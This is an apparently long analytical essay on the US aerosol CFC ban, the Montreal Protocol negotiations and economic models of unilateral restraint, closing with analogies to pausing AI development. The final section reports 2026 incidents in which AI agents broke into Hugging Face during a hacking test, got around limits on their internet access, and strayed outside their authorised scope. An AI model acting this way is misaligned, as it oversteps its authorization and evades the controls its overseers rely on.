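In 1986 the Reagan administration stopped asking for a worldwide aerosol ban because it expected most countries to refuse. According to Militello, it decided to propose an overall limit on CFCs and let the market determine which products would stop using them. That November the State Department obtained authority to negotiate a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by cuts. The administration had accepted the European argument that banning particular products would not contain growth, but its limit would take effect at once, unlike the European cap.

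American negotiators also stopped presenting their own rules as the model. At a workshop in Virginia in September 1986, Benedick said that protecting the ozone layer required "globally synchronized measures", according to UNEP. Meanwhile, the EC had begun to fit its policy to the treaty timetable. In November 1985, the European Commission (1985) proposed fully reviewing its CFC measures in the second half of 1986 so that governments would have the results for the last stages of the talks.

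The new baseline took away the credit that the Americans had sought in January 1985. Militello says 1986 was chosen to prevent cheating, presumably because the year was almost over when talks resumed that December and nobody had time to inflate the figures. He mentions no concession to the Americans in return for giving up the peak year.

The United States used roughly 360,000 tons of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974, the peak year, and produced 238,000 tons in 1986. A 50 percent cut from the peak would have allowed it about 180,000 tons a year, while the same cut from 1986 allowed about 119,000. This comparison of use with production is only approximate, but it suggests that the 1986 baseline lowered the US allowance by some 60,000 tons a year. It also made the treaty more protective, because under a peak-year baseline the United States could have increased its CFC use for several years and still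 met a 20 percent cut.

The new target was easier to meet for countries that still used CFC sprays than for the United States, which had almost none left to give up. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a study for the US Department of Energy, reports that sprays accounted for 136,000 of the 259,000 tons of the two CFCs that the EC consumed in 1986, or 52.6 percent. The EC could therefore have met the treaty's full 50 percent cut in consumption of those two chemicals just by ending CFC sprays.

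This advantage was partly temporary. The treaty set one combined limit for five CFCs, weighted by how much ozone each could destroy, so growth in the solvent CFC-113 could offset some of the cuts in sprays. By 1989 the EC and many other governments supported a complete phaseout by 2000. McDonald concluded that the Europeans had mainly gained time, because they could meet the early deadlines by cutting sprays while they looked for substitutes in refrigeration and foam.

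The EC could still make cheap cuts in aerosol sprays, which also made it easier for it to sign. American negotiators had no equivalent cuts to offer. If the United States had still been using large amounts of CFCs in sprays, it could have proposed that both sides end them together, and the first stage of the treaty would have been cheap for everyone. But there were no treaty talks in 1978 where it could have made that offer. Keeping the sprays as a bargaining chip until 1987 would have meant nine more years of emissions, with no assurance that the Europeans would have offered anything in return.

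### Limiting production or consumption

The old disagreement about what to control returned in a new form in 1987. Robert Reinstein, a trade official who negotiated the treaty's control article for the United States, recalled in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that the Americans wanted to limit consumption, which counts imports and leaves out exports, while the Europeans wanted to limit only production.

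Reinstein thought a production limit would give European companies "a lock on the global market" because they could supply their customers at home by exporting less, leaving importing countries to bear the shortage. He recalled that about 40 percent of European output went abroad. By McDonald's figures, it was 30 percent in 1986. Reinstein may have been thinking of the ratio of exports to the EC's own consumption, which was 43 percent.

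His reasoning holds with the lower figure. In 1986 the EC produced about 372,000 tons of the two main CFCs and exported 111,000. Halving production would have left 186,000 tons. If the EC had stopped exporting, it would have had to cut its own use by only 28 percent, which it could have done by giving up about half of its CFC sprays. European makers of refrigerators and foam would have had all the CFCs they needed, while countries without CFC factories would have lost their supply.

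A limit on consumption alone, by contrast, would have let a country make as much as it liked for sale abroad, because the formula subtracts exports. The Commission had raised this objection in February 1985 against the Toronto Group's fourth option, which limited use but not production. So there were good reasons for both positions, though each also suited the side that held it.

Reinstein says he worked out the compromise over dinner with a friend at the European Commission, with whom he had once negotiated steel agreements. The treaty would limit both production and consumption, but let companies transfer production rights between countries. Chemical plants run poorly when they operate much below 70 percent of capacity, and it is cheaper to close some and keep the others busy. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose the compromise, so they asked the Swedish delegate to do it.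 Both then called the proposal interesting and promised to take it home for consideration.

The double limit, on both production and consumption, reduced the advantage that sprays gave the Europeans. If the EC had ended CFC sprays and changed nothing else, its consumption would have fallen by more than half, but its production would have fallen by only 37 percent. It would still have had to cut production by nearly 50,000 tons by exporting less or reducing other uses.

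Reinstein says the Europeans accepted the compromise fairly easily, while EPA resisted until the first week of the final conference in Montreal. He blames that resistance on EPA's hostility to the EC and a personal quarrel between Benedick and Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the Commission's environment director. His account deserves some caution because he gives himself a central part and worked for the US Trade Representative, one of the offices that Secretary of State Shultz had to stop from weakening the treaty, according to the National Security Archive. But the treaty did limit both production and consumption and allow transfers, as he describes. The aerosol ban plays no part in his story, and he recalls an argument about who would control the supply of CFCs.

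### What gave the Americans influence in 1987

Some people still gave the United States credit for the ban. In September 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* described the country as one of the leaders in pressing for international controls since 1978. But the article was about a late American proposal that diplomats feared would delay ratification. It also reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel had suggested people could protect themselves with hats and dark glasses. Foreign governments judging how serious the Americans were had to weigh a nine-year-old ban against what officials were saying that summer.

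Threats of trade restrictions may have mattered more than the American example. Congress was drafting restrictions on imports from countries that did not share the burden of cutting CFCs. According to a note in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Senator John Chafee asked Benedick in May 1987 whether his bills had helped the talks on a strong treaty. Benedick said they had, though he was unlikely to tell a senator otherwise. Still, the treaty itself banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and provided for later limits on products containing them. Reinstein says the aim was to show countries such as South Korea that they could not gain customers by refusing to join.

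The ban may have made these threats more believable, since the United States had already restricted CFCs on its own. But this effect is hard to separate from the influence of the US market, which foreign manufacturers needed to keep.

European politics also changed during the talks. The past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers' committee drew up the EC's initial positions, and each chair served for six months. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* explains that once Britain, which opposed strict controls, had rotated out of this group, the others could support tougher limits. Britain could still block them in the full committee, which worked by consensus. The rotation explains at least part of the EC's greater flexibility in 1987 and was unrelated to the US aerosol ban.

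### The ozone hole as a rival cause

The British discovery of the ozone hole, published two months after the Vienna conference, is the most obvious alternative explanation for the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe credit it with breaking the stalemate, and Reinstein called it "one of the big events affecting the negotiations". Benedick gave it a much smaller role, telling the Senate that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Militello also calls its effect negligible, but he cites Benedick's book for this, so his account is not independent support for Benedick's view.

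These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Benedick described how scientists judged the hole as evidence, while Maxwell and Briscoe wrote about its effect on the public and politicians. Politicians could worry about the hole before chemists had agreed on its cause, and even Benedick called it "alarming".

Both accounts have weaknesses. Benedick presents the treaty as a triumph of foresight, in which governments acted on theory before they had proof of harm, and giving the ozone hole a large role would weaken that account. Maxwell and Briscoe studied DuPont and American politics, so their work is more reliable on what changed in the United States than on what changed in Brussels or Tokyo.

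The Antarctic ozone hole may have made one existing argument more persuasive. In January 1985 the Americans had warned of a sudden decline in ozone once chlorine passed a threshold, and the Europeans had called them alarmist. Four months later the British reported a sudden decline. Even someone who doubted that CFCs had caused it would have found it harder to insist that ozone could only change slowly. The hole could not have given negotiators proof that CFCs were the cause, because the expedition that found high levels of chlorine over Antarctica was still at work when they met in Montreal, and its preliminary results came out about two weeks after they had signed.

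Other causes are hard to separate from the ozone hole because they appeared in the same two years. CFC production was rising again, and about 150 scientists from several countries had completed a joint assessment of the ozone layer, which the Commission of the European Communities co-sponsored. In 1980 the Commission had doubted whether American models could be trusted, but that objection was harder to raise against a study it had helped sponsor.

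The aerosol ban was in force both when the talks failed in 1985 and when they succeeded in 1987, so it cannot by itself explain the different outcomes. The Antarctic ozone hole can explain some of the difference. Governments had already agreed at Vienna to resume talks before British scientists published its discovery, so the hole more likely affected how much governments were willing to concede. In 1985 neither side wanted a rule that required much more of it than its existing laws did, but in 1987 both accepted such a rule.

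## What country comparisons and economic models show about acting first

Most of the countries that restricted CFC sprays early went on to press for a strict treaty. But public concern could have caused both, so the pattern doesn't show that the early rules led to the later support. In economic models, one country's cut can lead others to do less, because they already enjoy part of the benefit, or to do more, if they learn from it or it comes with conditions.

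### Early and late adopters

Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFC sprays at about the same time as the United States, and all four countries later belonged to the Toronto Group. The EC, which had settled for a 30 percent cut, resisted strict limits in 1987, with Britain, France and Italy the most cautious. However, Finland and Switzerland, which helped found the Toronto Group, and New Zealand, which supported strict limits in 1987, were not among the first to ban CFC sprays.

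*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, describes Americans as much more worried about ozone than Europeans were. Americans could easily picture skin cancer and lost little by giving up spray cans, so they quickly bought fewer aerosols. The same concern led Congress to amend the Clean Air Act in 1977, and it could have kept the government interested in a treaty even without the aerosol ban.

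Cost may also affect both whether a country bans sprays and whether it supports international limits. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to ICI, the main British producer. A domestic ban and an international limit would have hurt the same company. Isolating the effect of a ban would require comparing countries that banned sprays with countries that did not but had similar industries and equally worried publics. Too few countries acted early to make that comparison possible.

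Changes within one country are somewhat more informative. American policy on further controls shifted back and forth between 1980 and 1983 while the ban stayed in force, so a ban alone was evidently not enough to make a government want a treaty.

An early ban may not have been necessary either. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, says that the EC gave up its resistance after the Green party first won seats in the West German parliament, in 1983. The EC was still resisting in 1985, so the Greens can be only part of the explanation. But if he is partly right, domestic politics could turn a European government toward a treaty without an American-style ban.

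### Vulnerability and the cost of cutting

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, predict a government's position from how much environmental damage the country faces and how much reducing the pollution would cost. Their theory sorts countries into four groups. They first tested it in 1994 on the Montreal Protocol and a European agreement to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent.

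| | Low cost of cutting | High cost of cutting |
|---|---|---|
| High vulnerability | Pushers, who seek strict rules | Intermediates |
| Low vulnerability | Bystanders | Draggers, who resist strict rules |

The two researchers measured both factors, used thresholds or averages to place each country in a group, and compared the predictions with what governments did. The predictions were largely right for ozone. For sulphur, the theory explained only the pushers, and most other countries were passive. Ian Rowlands later applied the theory to climate policy and, according to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's summary, correctly predicted the behaviour of 11 of 24 countries. Random guessing among his three possible responses would have got about eight right.

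An aerosol ban could move countries between these groups in opposite directions. If it showed other governments that substitutes were cheap, those countries would move toward the low-cost column. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that falling costs made countries more willing to accept strict ozone rules. But the ban also used up America's cheap cuts, which moved the United States toward the high-cost column. On cost alone, the United States should have been less eager than the Europeans for further cuts in 1987. Yet it asked for much deeper cuts than they did, so fear of ozone loss, or industry's competitive motive, must have outweighed the cost.

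The problem of shared causes remains under this theory. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that governments respond to the danger they perceive, which can change even when the environment does not. They cite West Germany, which changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after Germans learned how badly it had damaged their forests. American worry about ozone in the 1970s could have produced both the spray ban and a high score for perceived vulnerability.

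### Whether countries would have cut CFCs anyway

The ozone layer is a public good because every country benefits from its protection, whether or not that country contributes. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested whether countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s looked like cooperation or like Nash behaviour, in which each country does what suits it best given what the others are doing. In their model, Nash behaviour implies that cuts should rise with national income in nearly a straight line, after allowing for differences in preferences.

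They found such a line. Political and civil freedoms also helped to explain the size of the cuts, and latitude had a marginal effect. In an earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch suggested that the treaty might be more symbolic than cooperative. If so, American diplomacy achieved little, and any standing the ban gave American diplomats mattered little too.

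The finding depends on doubtful data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the record, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP. The gap-filling method also seems to have created a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, the linear relationship no longer held.

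Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that their figures came from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, and were the information policymakers had at the time. This is a fair defence of using the figures to represent what a government believed about other countries, but it is less convincing for the government's own cuts, which it could judge from its companies' sales.

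Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, used a different method and reached the opposite conclusion, that the treaty required a real change. They estimated how CFC production rose with income per head between 1976 and 1988, when countries still managed CFCs on their own, and used that relationship to project what would have happened without a treaty. Their method assumes that governments would have kept behaving as they had before 1988, but the ozone hole might have led some to act more strongly even without a treaty. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied whether one country's decision to ratify the protocol affected another's, and rejected free riding as a motive. But ratifying is different from cutting emissions, and the protocol's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join.

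None of these studies isolates the effect of the 1978 ban. Those that measure cuts in the late 1980s may even make the United States look inactive, because it had already made its cheap cuts in aerosol sprays.

### Whether American cuts paid without a treaty

Sunstein argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol because it was a bargain for Americans, and that complying with it would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. He relies on EPA estimates from the late 1980s. The table gives amounts in billions of 1985 dollars.

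| | No controls | US acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the US | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits to the US | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. Without controls, EPA expected skin cancer to kill more than five million Americans by 2165, and the size of the benefit depends on how one values lives saved that far in the future. Even so, EPA would have to have overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of about 65 for the costs to exceed them.

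The United States still needed a treaty with other countries to protect the ozone layer in the long run. By acting alone, it would have prevented about a third of the expected ozone loss by 2050 but almost none of it by 2100, as emissions elsewhere grew. This would have delayed the damage by some decades, benefiting the people alive during that time.

These estimates apply to the protocol's cuts, and officials did not have them in 1978. The aerosol ban probably paid for itself too. EPA had forecast that consumers would save money on cheaper sprays and that the aerosol industry would lose money for only four years. If the consumer savings continued after that, they could eventually cover the industry's losses, even without counting the value of any cancer cases prevented.

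The protocol measured cuts from 1986 levels, so the earlier US decline in CFCs used in sprays did not count toward them. Sunstein therefore overstates how much the United States had done when he writes that it had essentially complied with the protocol before governments agreed to it.

Sunstein made the same argument in a 2012 newspaper column, and Grundmann replied that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive and that the treaty came about despite the Reagan administration's long resistance. Grundmann credits a coalition of scientists and officials at EPA, the State Department and elsewhere, along with American producers who wanted the same rules for their European competitors. However, he wrongly attributes the controls on nonessential uses to the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments, when the agencies used other laws.

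Grundmann cites Benedick's history of the negotiations as the standard account. But Sunstein quotes a passage from the same book in which Benedick calls a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers "a major break" in the administration's internal dispute. DeCanio (2003) also concludes in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that economic arguments played a significant part in the decision to lead the international effort.

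Both accounts can be partly right. In November 1986, the State Department obtained authority to negotiate cuts. The main dispute that the Council's study helped settle came the following year. The coalition therefore better explains why the United States asked for deep cuts, and the economic analysis helps explain why it did not back down.

Two published responses to Sunstein add little about ozone. In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, Magraw draws on his years in government to argue that no agreed cost-benefit analysis drove American climate policy. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan accept that governments weigh domestic costs and benefits, and mainly question Sunstein's proposals for a climate treaty.

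### What a cheap ban could signal

If the ban paid for itself, other governments could not take it as proof of generosity, because a government that cared only about its own citizens might have done the same. The ban also did not show that the United States would later accept a heavy cost to protect the ozone layer, since replacing the gas in spray deodorant was cheap.

Other countries could still have inferred from the ban how much harm the Americans expected. In a model by Brandt (2013), a credible unilateral cut signals that pollution is very damaging, and other countries respond by cutting more. But countries in the model also have a reason to distort their emissions before negotiations, so their partners should be wary of what a cut seems to reveal.

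The Europeans would have learned little from a signal of this kind in 1978, because their scientists could read the same American research and had their own doubts about it. American officials later weakened the signal. According to Sunstein, members of the US delegation said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since.

A cut in refrigeration or foams would have been a stronger signal, because only a government that took the danger seriously would have imposed it. The aerosol ban was better evidence that the American government could restrict a chemical based on a prediction than that it took the danger seriously. That could impress a company worried about the next rule, but it gave a foreign government little reason to make a sacrifice of its own.

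### How one country's cut can weaken an agreement

*Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) models two countries that pollute the same environment. One of them, perhaps under pressure from environmental groups, cuts its emissions by more than its narrow self-interest would justify. Without an agreement, the other country responds by cutting less. Total emissions still fall, but by less than the first country's extra cut.

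The result can be worse if the countries then negotiate. The treaty terms a country will accept depend on what it expects to happen without a treaty. If its neighbour has already promised to cut emissions anyway, it has less to fear from failed talks and can hold out for easier terms. Hoel shows that total emissions may then be higher than if the neighbour had made no advance cut.

A separate example with made-up numbers shows how one country responds to another's cuts. Countries A and B cut the same pollutant, and Q is the total of their cuts. Each country gains 12 − Q from one more unit of cuts, whoever makes it, so further cuts become less valuable as the total rises. Each country makes its easiest cuts first, so its cost for one more unit rises as it cuts more, and is set equal to its own cuts so far.

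If each country considers only its own costs and benefits, it keeps cutting until the cost of another unit equals the benefit to that country. Each therefore cuts 4 units, so Q is 8. At that point, another unit is worth 12 − 8 = 4 to each country and costs 4.

If A commits to cutting 7 units whatever B does, B chooses its own cut, *b*, so that 12 − (7 + *b*) = *b*, which gives 2.5. A cuts 3 more units than before and B cuts 1.5 fewer, so the total rises from 8 to 9.5.

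The table adds up each country's gains and subtracts its costs. The total gain is 12Q − Q²/2, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. The table also includes a treaty under which each country cuts 5 units.

| Case | A's cut | B's cut | Total cut | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts for itself | 4 | 4 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| A commits to 7 | 7 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 65.8 |
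| Treaty with equal cuts | 5 | 5 | 10 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

Both countries would prefer the treaty to acting for themselves. But if A commits to 7 before the talks, B will refuse to cut 5 because it does better by cutting only 2.5. The total cut is then 9.5 instead of 10, and A pays much more than under the treaty. A might still persuade B to do more by offering other terms, but it has already made its main concession.

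A might hope that its example will make cuts cheaper for B, by developing substitutes or showing that they work. If B returned to 4 units, Q would be 11, so B's fourth unit would be worth only 12 − 11 = 1 but cost 4. B's marginal cost would therefore have to fall to a quarter of its original level. Halving it would bring B's cut back only to about 3.3 units.

In this example, B would return to its original effort only if substitutes made each cut 75 percent cheaper. Hydrocarbon sprays easily met that standard for consumers, but the costly substitutes for refrigerants did not.

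How far B cuts back depends on whether further cuts become less valuable as total cuts rise. Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, cites an estimate that each 1 percent loss of ozone would raise the rate of skin cancer by 4 percent. If that ratio held at every level, and ozone loss rose in proportion to emissions, each further cut would be worth about as much as the last. With a constant value of 4 in the example, B would cut 4 units whatever A did. But if ozone would collapse suddenly beyond some level of chlorine, and A cut enough to remove that danger, B could become much less willing to act.

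EPA's forecasts suggest that American cuts alone would have brought Europe little benefit by 2100, though a European government that cared mostly about the next few decades had more reason to hold out.

The record does not clearly show the response that Hoel describes. CFC use in sprays outside the United States barely changed between 1977 and 1987. If other countries felt less need to act, something else, such as cheaper substitutes or their own publics' concern, offset that. The 1986 baseline fits his argument better, since the Americans got no credit in the treaty for their earlier cuts. But the treaty was much stricter than the freeze the Europeans had wanted, so the early American cut did not stop them from making concessions.

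### What the simple model leaves out

The numerical example leaves out trade. If A keeps its promise to cut 7 and insists that B cut 4, B would lose only 2.25 of its net gain of 65.8 by agreeing, so a trade penalty slightly larger than 2.25 would be enough to persuade it. Without a penalty, the same result would require a 75 percent fall in costs. This may be one reason the threat of American import restrictions mattered more in 1987 than the example the United States had set.

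Trade can also change B's response without any threat. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide a country's response to cuts elsewhere into three parts. It may free ride, attract polluting industry from the country that made the cuts, or change its policy because trade has changed its income. Richer people may want a cleaner environment, and if this effect is strong enough, B will cut more. For CFC sprays, little industry probably moved, because American companies replaced the gas at home and European production fell.

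Hoel's framework also leaves out time. *International Pollution Problems* (Zagonari, 1998) notes that the framework is static, so nobody in it learns. In reality, engineers in the first country to act may find a better valve that others can copy, or its scientists may change their estimate of the danger. Such a change worked against the United States in the early 1980s, when estimates of ozone loss fell.

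Reciprocity matters too. In the model, B does not care whether A has behaved fairly, but real governments may reward a country for going first or resent one that lectures them. Delegates showed some of that resentment in 1985, when each side accused the other of proposing only measures it had already taken.

The model also treats each country as having a single interest, which leaves out industry's competitive motive. A ban can lead domestic companies to lobby for a treaty even if it makes foreign governments less inclined to sign one.

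### How to design a unilateral rule that others will match

Coleman (2014), in *Unilateral Climate Regulation*, asks how a country that regulates alone can encourage others to follow. He writes about greenhouse gases and does not test what has worked, but much of his argument applies to CFCs.

He recommends conditional rules, in which a country promises to tighten its limits if others tighten theirs. In the example above, A could offer to cut 5 units if B did the same, but only 4 if B refused. B would gain by accepting, as long as each country trusted the other to keep its word. The total cut would be 10 units instead of 9.5, and A would pay about half as much as if it had committed to cutting 7.

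Coleman also wants a country that acts first to use subsidies or tariffs to limit the movement of polluting industry abroad. Otherwise, more polluting companies will end up in countries that refuse to regulate, and will have more influence over those countries' governments. He prefers simple rules that other countries can adopt without copying the rest of the first country's legal system. He also wants the costs to be easy to see, because governments need to measure each other's efforts in order to match them. For climate policy, he therefore favours carbon taxes and funding for green technology over trading systems and efficiency standards.

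The aerosol ban did well on some of these points. It was simple, other countries could copy it with a short list of exceptions, and it drove little industry abroad. But it was a poor basis for matching commitments. A government could compare its own spray ban with the American one, but could not easily judge how much control of refrigerants or foams would match it. A limit in tons, like the one in EPA's proposed 1980 freeze, would have made comparison easier.

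The ban was also unconditional. A threat to keep CFC sprays on sale until Europe gave them up would not have been very believable, because hydrocarbon sprays were cheaper and American consumers were already switching.

Making American cuts conditional on foreign ones would have made more sense for non-aerosol uses, where cuts were expensive and the United States had a real reason to wait for others. EPA's 1980 plan partly did this by putting off large cuts until other producers acted, in part to avoid lulling them into complacency. Coleman's approach would have turned those later cuts into an explicit offer that specified how much the United States would cut in return for a given foreign cut. The plan's freeze never took effect, so nobody learned whether the Europeans would have accepted such an offer.

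## What the case implies for unilateral restraint in AI

The aerosol ban gives some encouragement to people who want a country or company to restrain AI development before its rivals do, but less than the Montreal Protocol's fame suggests. Americans gave up CFC sprays easily because a cheaper propellant already existed, and foreign companies gained little from the change. A company that stopped building its most capable AI systems would have nothing comparable to sell, and a rival might overtake it within a year. A closer parallel to AI is 1986, when companies that expected strict domestic rules began to ask for international ones.

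Writers on AI rarely discuss the ban itself, so most comparisons between it and the events of 2026 are inferences from the ozone record rather than arguments AI researchers have made.

### How writers on AI use the ozone treaties

People who propose global limits on AI often cite the Montreal Protocol to show that governments can give up a dangerous technology together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want a single international facility to do all advanced AI research, with a worldwide moratorium on other training runs above a set amount of computing power. They describe the CFC phaseout as a precedent in which scientists discovered that CFCs were making a hole in the ozone layer, and governments agreed to stop producing them.

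That skips the aerosol ban and the rest of the eleven years between the first warning and the discovery of the hole. The omission matters because Hausenloy and colleagues expect AI limits to begin much as CFC limits did. They think the United States and a few other countries could impose their own moratoria, which could become the foundation of a treaty. The aerosol ban is the closest test of that idea in the history they cite, and Europe's limited response to it is a reason for caution.

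Other writers handle the precedent more carefully. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial help for poorer countries, and warns that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition. Aaron Scher, in a talk about a proposed treaty called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, cites Montreal to show that governments have done similar things before, but tells his audience not to conclude that such a treaty would be normal or easy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses CFCs only as an example of harm to bystanders, which it compares with pollution from data centres.

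*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the ozone treaties and arms control agreements to see how such treaties end. None of them sets conditions for the whole agreement to lapse. Under most proposals to limit AI, however, the limits would end once researchers had made further development safe. CFC rules became stricter as substitutes became available, whereas AI rules would presumably loosen as safety research advanced. An AI company that holds back is therefore delaying a product, not losing it permanently as a CFC producer did.

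*What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post about how societies banned chemical weapons, child labour and CFCs, includes a passage from the Rapid Transition Alliance, an environmental network, which credits the 1978 ban with spurring innovation and so giving DuPont alternatives to export to Europe. The record doesn't support this. American spray makers mostly switched to propane and butane, which were already on the market. DuPont had identified its main CFC substitute before the ban and stopped work on it in 1980.

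According to the post, companies support a ban once they know how to solve the problem and their competitors do not. That may describe the chemical industry after 1987, but it is a poor reason to expect an early AI ban to produce corporate allies.

### Whether a narrow step could replace wider rules

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

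The accord could cause a worse kind of complacency than the aerosol ban. The ban ended most of the remaining American spray use, so anyone it reassured had at least seen a real cut. The accord concerns how companies supervise themselves, so outsiders have no falling quantity to watch, and people might relax about a danger that had not shrunk at all. Two weeks before signing it, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord is more like the European decision of 1980, which mostly required what companies were already doing.

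So far there is little sign that the accord has quieted concern about AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, which signed the accord, published an essay warning that people could lose control of the technology. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, adding that "it can't wait until 2027", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But two months is a short time in which to judge the accord, and a voluntary accord is unlikely to satisfy a congresswoman who already wants a ban.

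Officials citing the accord as a reason to reject a bill would be better evidence of complacency. Historians have found hardly any such statements about the aerosol ban, but reporters and researchers can look for them as the AI debates happen. They would also have to allow for a president who would oppose regulation anyway. VOA reports that Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", and Reagan's dislike of regulation could on its own explain the lost years after 1980.

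A limited first step can also lead to further steps. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the ozone talks, described Montreal as a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. Modest cuts gave governments the confidence to accept larger ones. But the treaty's members had scientific panels to reassess the danger and binding schedules to revise. The United States had no comparable arrangement after 1978, and a voluntary accord doesn't provide one either.

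Narrow rules can also fail when something they don't cover keeps growing. Many proposals would cap the computing power used to train a model. Finke points out that developers would still make progress through better data and algorithms. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the computation needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen by two-thirds each year.

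If a cap cut the largest training runs to a tenth of their present size, and algorithms kept improving at the historical rate of about threefold a year, developers would make up the difference in about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). World CFC production took ten years to return to its 1976 level. Recovery in AI would probably take longer than the calculation suggests, because researchers with less computing power could run fewer experiments. Still, the calculation shows why *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan that would also restrict research into more capable AI, and why Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their cap over time.

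### Whether narrower systems could replace the restricted ones

The American switch away from CFC sprays persuaded few governments, even though the new sprays were cheaper and shoppers hardly noticed the difference. An AI company that hoped to lead by example would have much weaker evidence that restraint saves money or that customers hardly notice it.

Hausenloy and colleagues would not restrict narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud. In these fields a company could give up general-purpose systems without much loss, as deodorant makers gave up CFCs. But customers pay for the most capable models because one system can write software, do research and handle tasks that nobody listed in advance. Narrow tools are probably a poor substitute for that use, as propane was for CFCs in refrigerators.

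Several people who commented on *What does it take to ban a thing?* saw the difference in available substitutes as the main weakness of the analogy. One argued that manufacturers could replace CFCs with reasonably profitable alternatives, whereas AI companies have none. Another said chemists had been able to calculate that workable refrigerants existed, so they only had to learn to make them in bulk. This understates the difficulty, since the main substitute took more than a decade to reach production. But the chemists did know what they were looking for, while AI researchers don't know whether a system can be both as capable as the restricted ones and reliably safe.

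Hausenloy and colleagues concede much of this. They say evidence for safer designs is thin, and the designs they mention could not compete with ordinary models given more computing power. In the two-country example in the previous section, the second country returned to its original effort only once substitutes made cuts 75 percent cheaper, so a safer AI system that was merely tolerable would not be enough.

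A more hopeful commenter suggested that narrow AI might produce so much wealth that people would be content to wait for anything riskier. Others replied that no clear line separates narrow systems from general ones, and that companies would have good reason to blur the distinction. CFC regulators did not have this problem, because a can either contained CFC-12 or did not, although the agencies still had to argue over which uses were essential.

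### What the pauses of 2026 reveal

AI companies held back several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

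In September OpenAI paused training again after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

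These decisions show that a company can pause briefly without much harm to its business. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after ending the delay to its largest run. The decisions are weaker evidence that a company will make sacrifices for other people's safety. A model that ignores its instructions can attack the wrong target, drive away customers and bring lawsuits, so a company that cared only about itself might also have kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The aerosol ban is similarly weak evidence of sacrifice, because replacing the gas in spray cans was cheap enough to be in America's own interest.

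Shelving a finished model is more convincing than a two-week pause, because the company has already paid to develop the model. But outsiders know about the pauses mainly from the companies' own announcements. In the 1980s, a foreign official who doubted the American aerosol ban could check it by looking at American sales figures or examining a can.

The best sign in 2026 that one company's restraint can influence another came from a smaller step. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators a place inside it, whether or not other companies did the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. By November, *Look to the Skies* was reporting that leading companies had begun to give evaluators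 the same access as staff.

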